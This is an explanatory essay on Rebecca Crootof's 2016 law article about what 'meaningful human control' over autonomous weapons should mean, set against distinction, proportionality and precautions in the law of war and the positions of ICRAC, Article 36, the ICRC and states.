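# Rebecca Crootof's "A Meaningful Floor for 'Meaningful Human Control'"

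## The phrase "meaningful human control" and the rules of war

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) is a ten-page article by the American law scholar Rebecca Crootof about weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. It grew out of a symposium on legal and ethical issues in the technologies of conflict and was published in the *Temple International and Comparative Law Journal* (vol. 30, p. 53). Crootof was then at Yale Law School and is now a professor at the University of Richmond School of Law. States and campaigners widely agree that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they have never settled what the phrase means. Crootof thinks this may be an advantage, but she argues that no interpretation may conflict with or weaken the existing rules that protect people in an attack.

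Those existing rules are the "floor" of the title. Crootof does not set a minimum amount of human involvement below which a weapon would be unlawful, though a reader could easily read the title that way.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Crootof takes her definition of an autonomous weapon system from her 2015 article. Such a system can independently select and engage targets, using information it has gathered and constraints that people programmed into it. A missile-defence battery that detects an incoming rocket and fires at it without waiting for an order meets this definition, but a drone whose remote pilot picks the targets does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps to develop the law of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) and calls selecting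 and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon.

Both definitions cover weapons that armed forces already own. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire on their own under human supervision to protect ships, vehicles and bases. The ICRC adds loitering munitions, which search a wide area for long periods, and torpedoes that wait motionless under water and can attack without further orders.

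Specialists usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before the weapon carries it out. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon work and can veto what it does. When people are "off the loop", the weapon runs on its programming after activation, with no further human involvement.

Crootof illustrates how vague the phrase is by imagining three states that all endorse it. They could sign the same treaty yet take on different obligations. State X thinks meaningful human control means informed human approval of every action, so it wants a person in the loop. State Y accepts a person on the loop. State Z thinks the original programming already provides enough control.

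All of these positions are plausible. Supporters of a ban favour State X's reading because it permits only semi-autonomous weapons. To illustrate State Z's position, Crootof cites political scientist Charli Carpenter's report from the 2014 UN talks, where an American delegate implied that humans would of course control autonomous weapons because they are responsible for the programming. The ICRC described the same disagreement in terms of the stages of a weapon's life. People plainly exercise control when they develop a weapon and when they decide to activate it. In 2016, the ICRC still considered it an open question whether control at those two stages can make up for little or no control while the weapon is selecting and attacking targets.

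### Three rules for attacks, and separate rules for weapons

The floor consists of three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. They are set out mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding, so they bind even states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

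The first rule is distinction. Under article 48 of the Protocol, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. A gun crew may fire at an enemy tank but not at the school bus behind it. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight.

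An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. This is the rule of proportionality, stated in Article 51(5)(b). If a single ammunition truck stops beside a full apartment block, bombing it there would very probably break the rule, because dozens of deaths are to be expected, while bombing it an hour later on an empty road would not. The law gives no formula for comparing harm with advantage, so someone has to judge before the attack, using the information available then.

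Article 57(2)(a)(ii) adds the duty of feasible precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must choose their weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it as far as practicable. A commander who wants to destroy a bridge and has both guided missiles and unguided bombs may have to use the missiles, and to use them at night when nobody is crossing. According to the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, Article 57 also requires attackers to verify the target, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the law forbids it.

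These rules apply to people. A machine can do something that resembles distinction, such as firing only at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but the legal duty stays with the humans who deploy it. The ICRC and the campaigners against autonomous weapons agree on this.

All three rules govern how a force uses any weapon. Crootof also names two rules that make certain weapons unlawful however they are used. A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users must be able to aim it at lawful targets and spare unlawful ones. It also must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A rifle passes both tests, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has still committed a crime. A rocket too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city fails the first test, even if it hits a barracks.

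Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state is responsible for its own legal review, and the ICRC notes that few conduct one. Autonomy makes the review harder because it blurs the line between the two sets of rules. Reviewers of an ordinary artillery shell can leave distinction and proportionality largely to the officer who fires it. If the weapon itself does the targeting, the ICRC believes reviewers need to be very confident that it can do this lawfully. That requires them to foresee its effects, but states have no standard methods for testing how predictable or reliable such a weapon is.

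### How the phrase reached the United Nations

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons, is named after the clause on legal review. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the group coined "meaningful human control". It did so in April 2013 in a commentary on British policy, and presented the phrase to diplomats that November in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). The CCW is the UN treaty under which states restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers.

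The phrase took hold in May 2014, when the CCW states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. For that meeting Article 36 (2014) circulated a revised memorandum, which Crootof treats as the first influential use of the phrase. The memorandum starts with two cases that hardly anyone would defend. In one, a weapon roams at will and kills people without reporting back to an operator. In the other, a person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop, so the group thought terms like "in the loop" were inadequate and added the word "meaningful". It asked states to make meaningful human control over individual attacks an explicit legal requirement, because commanders have to judge the legality of each attack.

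The proposal won much more support than the demand for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition that Article 36 helped to found, counted only five delegations at the meeting that called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. It reported that most states that spoke stressed meaningful human control. The Campaign had an interest in reporting success, but UNIDIR also found that many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it first. The United States was less enthusiastic, and an American official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

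The phrase gained support for several reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, point out that anyone can understand it and that it is ambiguous enough for governments with opposed views to accept. It also let diplomats avoid a dispute they could not resolve over where automation ends and autonomy begins. Crootof's related explanation is that so many automatic and even autonomous weapons were already in use that people found it hard to say exactly what worried them about the new ones, and the phrase gave them a name for that worry.

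UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control". Some now meant control over a weapon system as a whole, some meant control over its critical functions, and others still meant control over each attack, so a state could satisfy one of these demands and fail another.

### Four accounts of what control requires

Crootof compares four attempts to say what the phrase demands. The strictest came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which introduced itself to the 2014 meeting as a founding member of the Campaign. ICRAC named three minimum conditions:

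- Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and has to be in a position to respond if anything there has changed since the planning stage.
- Someone must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target, on the need to attack it and on the likely incidental harm.
- There must be a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

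Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked in the opposite direction, from present practice to a standard. They looked at how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons today. One example is a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that only the sensors can detect. They then asked what the acceptable cases have in common and arrived at three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively.

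"Sufficient" replaces ICRAC's "full" here, and the law determines what is sufficient. No one has to be able to recall a weapon after launch, and no single person has to know everything. A soldier who storms a building may rely on the officer who chose it, and each is responsible for their own part.

Article 36 (2016) divided meaningful human control into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human judgment and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. Much of this work falls to designers, testers and military institutions, and less of it to the person who fires the weapon. The group's most concrete claim is that, in surroundings of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less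 predictable, and so less under control. But complexity varies, and a wide stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

Article 36 was more flexible than ICRAC about intervention. In a companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes allowed that another system or process might intervene in place of a human, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. Article 36 also left states to negotiate how much of each element is enough.

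The fourth account is not really a definition, although Crootof presents it as one. She writes that for the Red Cross meaningful human control "entails" strict operational constraints on the task, the targets, the surroundings, and the area and time of operation, along with scope for human oversight and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The passage comes from the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2016), a statement to that year's CCW meeting, where it describes weapons already in use. The ICRC said that effective control over these weapons "seems to be closely linked" to such constraints, and also to the weapon's predictability and reliability, which Crootof's quotation leaves out. In the same statement, the ICRC called on states to determine what kind and degree of human control the law and ethics require, so it probably did not think its list had settled that question.

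The differences between the four are easiest to see with a real weapon. Article 36 described sensor-fused munitions, which a crew fires over a chosen area. Sensors then scan for a heat signature like that of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that matches. The crew can do nothing after launch, and a tractor or a school bus might also match.

ICRAC's conditions rule this weapon out, since nobody can abort the attack or react if a bus turns into the road once it is under way. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would permit it where a trained crew knows what the sensors respond to and enough about the area to judge that the attack is lawful. Under Article 36's elements, a small area and a short search would count in its favour, but it would count against the weapon that in 2014 neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects fit the target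 profile. Of the factors on the ICRC's list, the tight limits on area, time and type of target favour the weapon, while the lack of any means of deactivation counts against it. The ICRC did not say how to weigh these factors.

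## Crootof's argument for a vague standard limited by existing law

Crootof does not choose among the four accounts of control. She thinks states could adopt the standard before they agree on its meaning, as long as they exclude certain readings from the start. Her article leaves a few steps unstated, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People agree about meaningful human control only in extreme cases, and more detailed definitions just move the disagreement to new words.
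2. When states make rules for new technology, a vague standard can serve them better than a precise one, because they can agree on it early and work out its content later.
3. States may therefore do well to adopt the standard while its meaning is still open.
4. Some readings of an open standard would put human control ahead of the protection that people now have in an attack.
5. More control is not worth a loss of that protection.
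6. States should therefore reject any reading that conflicts with or weakens distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.

For the fifth point Crootof offers mainly an example, and a critic could accept everything before it and still stop there.

### Why better definitions do not settle the matter

A well-trained, well-informed person who monitors a weapon and approves everything it does clearly has meaningful control, unlike Article 36's button-pusher, who fires whenever a light comes on. Crootof calls the button-pusher a "human rubber stamp", who will probably take the blame if the weapon hits the wrong people.

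Many cases lie between the two, such as Crootof's example of cyber defence. An attack on a computer network can unfold faster than anyone can read an alert, so defenders want software that responds by itself. Attackers who face automated defences have the same reason to automate. Crootof thinks it would be dangerous to require a person to approve every action. She asks whether cyberspace needs a different standard from other kinds of warfare, but does not answer.

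Defining "meaningful human control" does not eliminate its imprecision. Two states that disagree about whether a gunner has "meaningful" control could both adopt Horowitz and Scharre's three components and still disagree about whether the gunner had "sufficient information" or "proper training". Crootof considers this progress, since the new disagreement is about something more specific.

It is also unclear, as UNIDIR noted in 2014, whether people are supposed to control the whole weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Even a single attack has several aspects: why someone chose the target, how the weapon applies force, whom it harms, and when and where. A commander who sends a loitering munition after enemy radars decides why and how to attack, but leaves the exact time and place to the weapon. Nobody has settled which level of command counts either, since the officer who writes the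 rules of engagement, the one who orders the attack and the person who carries it out all exercise some control.

Later diplomacy supports this part of the argument. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General reported on what states thought control should include. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, reviews the list in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). It begins with "sufficient information" about the weapon and its surroundings, the term Crootof had expected states to argue over. It also includes the ability to exercise judgment to the extent that international humanitarian law requires, which Zamani points out could refer only to the existing rules or could call for new ones.

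### Agreeing first and specifying later

Crootof thinks the vagueness of "meaningful human control" may be a strength because international law depends on the consent of states. Governments often find it easier to endorse a broad principle and argue about its content afterwards. Her example is the right to life, which states proclaimed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 despite their different views on abortion and capital punishment. States did some of the later work, adopting a binding treaty in 1966 and a protocol in 1989 that abolished the death penalty for those that joined it. But this took four decades, and weapons change faster than that.

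The phrase's openness also lets people other than diplomats and lawyers contribute, including weapon designers, activists and philosophers. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" with this in mind. It describes meaningful human control as a "space for discussion and negotiation" and argues that alternatives such as "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states defined them. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, "meaningful human control" was still the preferred term at a 2024 conference in Vienna, which drew participants from over 140 countries.

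Crootof's other reason for a vague standard is that technology changes. A treaty that required a radio link between weapon and operator, for instance, might be obsolete within a few years. A flexible term can rule out the extremes now and leave room for weapons not yet designed.

Crootof supports a vague standard by analogy with the existing bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both bans are vague. How they apply to some weapons is clear, but states can disagree in good faith about others. Crootof suggests that a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control might be a useful addition.

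The dispute over anti-personnel landmines is an example of such a disagreement, with both sides interpreting the same rule against indiscriminate weapons. Campaigners argued that because these mines explode no matter who steps on them, they were inherently indiscriminate and already illegal. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which automatically destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. A mine that deactivates after a few weeks will not maim a farmer ten years later, but while it is live, it will explode whether a farmer or a soldier steps on it.

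But the history of landmines also counts against Crootof's argument, because the general rule never settled the dispute over them. The states that wanted to eliminate anti-personnel mines wrote a specific treaty in 1997, which also covers smart mines, and the United States did not join it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) relies on such specific precedents. It notes that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control, and concludes that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control.

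### Whether a vague duty can guide anyone

Matthew Miller, a lawyer in the US Army, agrees with Crootof that an ambiguous term can help states reach consensus, and cites her on this point in *Command Responsibility* (2021). But he thinks such a term has little value once someone has to apply it as a legal obligation. An engineer designing a weapon needs to know whether it must have an abort function, and cannot work that out from the word "meaningful".

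Miller's own solution is to define the standard through commanders' existing duties. A commander would need to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected.

Others have made similar complaints. Horowitz and Scharre warned that the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to solve the problem. In 2019, the American delegation at the UN talks said the phrase "obscures rather than clarifies the genuine challenges". According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the lack of clarity makes the concept less useful for making law.

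Crootof also quotes a warning, from a report on the 2015 UN meeting, that a vague legal criterion of this kind could undermine existing targeting law "by introducing ambiguity". Her floor partly addresses this concern by giving states a way to resolve the ambiguity if the standard and the existing rules conflict.

Crootof answers the charge that a vague standard is useless by arguing that states would define it as they applied it. Before a state adopts a new weapon, its lawyers would ask whether people can meaningfully control it, in addition to their existing questions. Their decisions would add up to state practice, which would gradually make the standard concrete.

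This could work, but few states review their weapons at all, so other governments have little practice to follow or object to. The organization Article 36 doubts that reviews are enough even where they happen, because autonomous weapons may weaken the tests that reviewers apply. Zamani has more faith in reviews and wants states to build human control into them. Yet in 2025, nine years after Crootof's article, Zamani concluded that the standard was still neither clear nor enforceable.

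Crootof later asked for more precision, at least from domestic regulators. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price looked at laws that put a person into an algorithmic decision, in fields from medicine to the military. They found that regulators often do this "sloppily", in ways that set up both the person and the system to fail. Policymakers see a weakness in the algorithm and add a human to make up for it, but the combination has problems of its own. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want regulators to make clear what the human is there to do, such as correct errors, bear responsibility or slow things down.

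Crootof has not quite changed her mind, since a legislature can pass a precise rule by majority vote, while a treaty on weapons needs the consent of rival powers. But if an unclear role sets people up to fail, leaving the standard open for years has a drawback that the 2016 article does not address.

### Catapults, missile defences and bombers

More control often means more protection. Crootof writes that an operator with more control is more likely to be able to take feasible precautions. The floor matters only when more control does not bring more protection, and her main example of a definition that could have this result is ICRAC's.

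ICRAC requires full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Crootof replies, following Horowitz and Scharre, that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult and have never been able to call back a thrown rock. If ICRAC's conditions applied to every attack, they would outlaw most projectiles. They would also outlaw defensive systems that are useful because they work without human deliberation. Such a system may detect, track and fire at an incoming missile before anyone on the ship knows it is there.

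Crootof's reading of ICRAC seems fair, though ICRAC might answer that it was describing an ideal. Its chair, Noel Sharkey, restated the conditions almost word for word four years later in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). The paper does call this level of control "the ideal" and allows that it could also be acceptable for a person to choose from a list of targets that a computer has drawn up, given enough time to think. But it ends by listing the same conditions as necessary. It also rejects any weapon that attacks unless someone vetoes it within a limited time, which is how many missile defences work.

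A definition that outlaws catapults is impractical. To show that it would also weaken the protection of civilians, Crootof gives a hypothetical case in which more human control means more harm. A commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber flown by a human pilot. The munition keeps the attacker's own troops at a distance, which reduces the physical and psychological risk to them. It is also accurate, so the attacker can use less explosive force from far away, which makes bystander deaths less likely. A rule that favoured the bomber because it has a human on board would put both the attacker's troops and bystanders at greater risk.

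### An invented example with numbers

Crootof gives no figures, so this case and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher parked in a village and has two options. A pilot could identify the launcher by sight and drop a large bomb. An autonomous munition could search the village for the launcher's radar signature and strike with a small warhead, but nobody could recall it.

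| | Piloted aircraft | Autonomous munition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the wrong vehicle | 1% | 5% |
| Civilian deaths if it hits the wrong vehicle | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian deaths if it hits the launcher | 4 | 1 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.06 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 |

The munition makes five times as many mistakes, but it is expected to kill far fewer civilians because its warhead is much smaller. If the small difference in reliability does not matter to the commander, the duty of feasible precautions favours the munition. A standard that required a person to select every target would rule the munition out, adding about 2.6 expected deaths per attack. Crootof wants states to reject such readings of "meaningful human control".

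The result depends on knowing the error rate. The munition is the better choice unless it picks the wrong vehicle more than about 34% of the time. If tests showed only that the rate in a village like this was between 2% and 50%, the commander could not tell which weapon was safer, and the case for a human pilot would be much stronger.

The floor also depends on more than the number of deaths. A munition that hit the wrong vehicle one time in four would still have the lower expected death toll in this calculation, at 3.25, but a lawyer could reasonably call it indiscriminate.

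A treaty banning the munition would not, strictly speaking, conflict with the existing rules. The duty of precautions only concerns options available to the attacker, so the commander could use the aircraft instead without breaking any of the three rules, provided the attack was proportionate. States have accepted bans like this before. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, even where gas might kill fewer people than shells would. To object to the ban on the munition, Crootof has to rely on the other half of her limit, that the standard must not weaken protection in practice. Applying that half requires comparing likely outcomes, and states will often disagree about those.

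### Distance is not the same as autonomy

The choice between munition and bomber supports Crootof's argument less than it first appears to, because most precision-guided munitions do not select their own targets. Someone chooses the target and the weapon steers itself there, which is why Miller classes GPS-guided bombs and cruise missiles as weapons with a human in the loop. The munition in Crootof's example may therefore involve as much human control over target selection as the bomber, though it clearly puts the attacker farther from the target.

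The bomber's pilot may also have less control than one would think. In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, Merel Ekelhof described a routine mission, drawing on research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot receives the coordinates and an estimate of civilian harm, flies to the release area and presses a switch at about the moment the computer suggests. The bomb then uses GPS to guide itself to the coordinates. The pilot did not choose the compound, will probably never see it and makes no legal assessment during the flight.

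Ekelhof concludes that many people share control in modern targeting and that looking for it only in the cockpit makes little sense. This supports what Crootof says about levels of command. But it also means that a piloted bomber and a guided munition may differ very little in human control, since the same planners could have chosen the target for both.

The example is effective against ICRAC, whose conditions many guided munitions would fail because nobody can abort them. It does not show that weapons which choose their own targets are safer for civilians. Crootof argues for that by analogy, saying that autonomous weapons promise still more distance and accuracy and so "may" reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. Yet her other article of 2016 concluded that they will inevitably make mistakes with horrific consequences, and in *Humans in the Loop* her co-author Price jokingly calls this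 the view of a "skeptical, progress-hating monster". The example cannot settle whether the promised gains are real, because that is a question of evidence.

### Whose safety counts

Crootof states her limit differently in different parts of the article. In the introduction, she calls an interpretation unacceptable if it conflicts with or undermines the three targeting rules. In the last sentence, she says states must reject any definition that prioritises control "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

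The three rules protect civilians, and enemy soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight. The safety of the attacker's own troops matters only indirectly, for example when a commander decides that a precaution is not feasible because too many of them would die.

The difference matters for a warship defending itself against missiles far out at sea, with no civilians nearby. A rule requiring the crew to approve every shot at an incoming missile could get sailors killed, but it would not weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. The limit in Crootof's introduction would allow this rule, while the one in her conclusion would apparently forbid it. The conclusion would also allow the rule if "soldiers and civilians" meant that both groups must be worse off. She probably did not mean that, because she also objects to ICRAC's conditions on the ground that they might expose troops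 to unnecessary risk.

The narrower version is easier to defend, because the three rules already bind states, and states have no good reason to object to a limit that preserves those rules. The broader version would give governments an argument against almost any human check on a weapon, since nearly every check takes time and delay can endanger troops.

### What the standard still adds

If human control may never override existing law, it is fair to ask why anyone needs the standard. Horowitz and Scharre similarly ask those who want control as a separate requirement what problem remains if a weapon can meet all the law's demands. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that repeating one common element of the definitions, that commanders make informed decisions, "does not add value" because the law of war already requires it. Crootof denies that the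 standard would close the accountability gap, in which a weapon commits a serious violation and nobody is criminally liable.

But the floor only stops the standard from reducing protection. States can still use the standard to demand more than the law does now. If both weapons in the village had been expected to kill the same number of civilians, a rule favouring the pilot would have been compatible with the floor. Horowitz and Scharre mention a more realistic case, in which a weapon is lawful when it works properly but still unsafe, because one malfunction could make it attack many wrong targets. Requiring that someone be able to switch off a weapon that searches for hours would reduce that danger, and the three rules do not clearly require this.

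Another answer from Article 36 concerns the word "attack". Commanders must apply the three rules to each attack, but the law does not say exactly how large a single attack can be. If a group of enemy vehicles is in a limited area that the commander knows well, it may be reasonable to release one weapon against all of them and judge this as one attack. If the same vehicles are scattered over a whole province, the commander knows much less about what else is there, and a single judgment made at the start can hardly cover every strike.

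Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will lead states to treat larger and larger operations as one attack. An operation might then look proportionate as a whole even though some of its strikes would be illegal on their own. To prevent this, the group wants states to require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

That use of the standard is compatible with Crootof's floor because it helps keep the three rules effective. It also exposes a gap in her argument. She treats the existing rules as a fixed basis for how states should interpret human control, but the rules' effect depends on what counts as an attack, which is not fixed. A state that interpreted that term broadly enough could claim to respect all three rules while civilians lost much of the protection the floor is supposed to preserve.

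## Whether human control is a legal duty of its own

Crootof judges human control by what it does for the people the rules of war protect. Many campaigners think a person must control the use of force even where a machine would obey those rules perfectly. Some lawyers and governments disagree, arguing that the law requires only that the machine obey the rules and that a separate test of control could make things worse.

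Suppose an army has a sentry gun that is as good as its best troops at telling fighters from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An enemy soldier walks into range, armed and showing no sign of surrender. The law allows the army to kill that soldier. The dispute is over whether a person has to make the decision to fire.

### The case for a separate duty

In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that machines that select and attack targets without human intervention could not comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, would probably create an accountability gap, and would violate human dignity. They use these arguments to work out what a treaty on human control, such as a sixth protocol to the CCW, should contain.

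The first argument does not apply to the sentry gun, which is assumed to comply with the law. The accountability argument still applies, because even a very reliable gun will sometimes fail and someone may have to answer for it. If the gun never failed, only the dignity argument would apply.

Proponents of the dignity argument think killing is so grave that someone has to recognise the victim as a human being and take the decision as their own. A sensor that matches a shape to a stored profile cannot do this. On this view, killing the enemy soldier with the gun wrongs him, even though a human sentry could lawfully have fired the same shot.

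A related argument is that human control leaves room for moral judgment. The law permits the sentry to shoot but does not require it. A human sentry might see that the soldier is a terrified teenager who has lost his unit, and hold fire, whereas a gun programmed to do whatever the law allows would shoot. Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, told the 2014 meeting in Geneva that meaningful human control can require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". Crootof quotes this remark and the group's reasons for preferring "meaningful" to words like "effective" and "sufficient". One reason was that those words are "outcome driven", so Article 36 evidently did not value control only for its results.

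Human Rights Watch adds that lawyers already know how to work with the idea of control. Some areas of law make control the threshold for liability, and others require whoever has control to prevent harm. These precedents make a duty of control feasible, but they do not show that armies already have such a duty in war.

Human rights law may offer a stronger basis for requiring human control. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) analyses it alongside international humanitarian law, as the two main bodies of law that regulate armed conflict. Human rights law has stricter rules on killing. The ICRC notes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC fears that weapons built to attack people on a battlefield will later be used in policing, where that stricter standard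 applies.

Ordinary weapons pose a problem for the dignity argument. An artillery crew that shells a trench ten kilometres away never sees the people it kills, and few lawyers think this makes artillery unlawful. A defender could reply that an officer at least decided to attack that trench at that moment, while nobody decided anything about the soldier in front of the sentry gun. This is a fair reply, but it makes the dignity argument depend on how specific the human decision has to be.

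Dignity is also irrelevant when the target is an incoming rocket. The dignity argument therefore supports a ban on machines that target people better than it supports a duty to control every weapon. The ICRC similarly wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. But its reasons are mostly about compliance with the law. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

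### The claim that custom already requires it

Crootof notes that some writers infer from the lack of opposition to meaningful human control that it is already customary law, either as a new rule or as an old one that people have only recently noticed. If they are right, states need no treaty, because custom binds every state except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

Crootof's example is the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote of "an emerging norm" of control over targeting and violent force. That is a weaker claim, since an emerging norm does not yet bind anyone.

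The Statute of the International Court of Justice defines custom as "a general practice accepted as law", so anyone who asserts a customary rule has to prove both the practice and its acceptance as law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the Court required the practice to be extensive and virtually uniform, and to include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For autonomous weapons, those are presumably the states that build them. Acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, means that states follow the practice because they believe the law obliges them to. Silence can be evidence of this belief, but according to the UN's International Law Commission (2018), only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

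Meaningful human control does poorly on both counts. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire on their own while people watch. This practice fits a rule that someone must supervise a weapon, but contradicts one requiring someone to approve every shot.

The statements of support are hard to read as acceptance of a legal rule. The Czech Republic declared in 2015 that decisions to end a life must remain under meaningful human control, and added that the challenge was to establish what this would entail. The word "must" could express a legal, moral or political duty. States that endorse a phrase while disputing its meaning have accepted at most what those meanings share. That might be a rule against weapons that nobody controls at all, and the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons probably covers most of those.

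In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no customary ban on their use, even though the UN General Assembly had condemned it in many resolutions. The Court reached this conclusion partly because a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence. States that are developing autonomous weapons could similarly argue that resolutions against those weapons do not establish a customary ban.

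Crootof reports the claim about customary law without adopting it. She writes that a prohibition on uncontrollable weapons "might usefully join" the existing ones, which suggests she does not think it is already in force.

### The case that existing law is enough

The law scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman start from the purpose of the rules of war, which is to govern whom an attack may strike, how much civilian harm is acceptable and what the attacker must do to reduce it. In a passage that Crootof quotes, they argued that a standard of meaningful human control is in some important respects "quite at odds with the fundamental structure" of this law. In an earlier article with Daniel Reisner (2014), they wrote that what should matter as automation advances is "ever greater compliance with the core obligations of the law of armed conflict".

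By this standard, the sentry gun is an improvement if it makes fewer mistakes than the troops it replaces. A rule that a person must approve each shot would bring back some of the troops' mistakes. It could also lead lawyers to look less closely at the expected harm of an attack, because the presence of a human operator might reassure them.

Several governments also had doubts about the concept, finding it "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report on the 2015 CCW meeting, which Crootof quotes. The report recorded a widespread understanding that a weapon needs "some kind of human control" to be legally and ethically acceptable. The sceptics apparently objected less to human control than to making it a legal test.

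The United States has its own formula. Both the 2012 and January 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 require that weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". "Judgment" is easier to satisfy than "control". A commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a munition that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, but has no control over the munition after launch. "Appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive is also a policy that the department can revise by itself, not an admission that international law demands anything similar.

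Russia puts more emphasis on human control, but hardly treats it as a legal duty. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with international humanitarian law. But he wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, and saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. A March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint lists Russia and the United States among the countries that oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices.

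The position that existing law suffices is strongest when someone has established that a weapon complies with it. Few states carry out legal reviews, so in practice a weapon may go unchecked. Proportionality is another difficulty because it requires judgment. If only a person can make that judgment, existing law already requires some human control, and the disagreement is about how much and at what point.

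### Where Crootof stands

Like the campaigners, Crootof thinks existing law may be incomplete. Her proposal would let a state's lawyers reject a new weapon solely because it lacks meaningful human control, even if it passed every older test. Anderson and Waxman see no need for such a test.

Crootof agrees with Anderson and Waxman that the existing rules take priority if they conflict with a requirement of human control. She cites both scholars when she argues that ICRAC's definition threatens the targeting rules, and she supports the floor itself with the 2014 sentence about ever greater compliance. She also cites an article in which Michael Schmitt argues that lawyers need not treat "humanity" as a separate requirement because the existing rules already take it into account. Anderson and Waxman object to a separate requirement of control on much the same grounds.

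Crootof would allow states to insist on human sentries if human sentries protected everyone as well as the sentry gun did, but if the gun were clearly safer, she would reject a reading of the standard that ruled it out. Dignity plays no part in her argument, so she has no reply to someone who accepts that the gun is safer and still objects to it. Such a person could say that some prohibitions are justified even if more people die as a result, and she does not explain why a ban on the gun would not be one of them.

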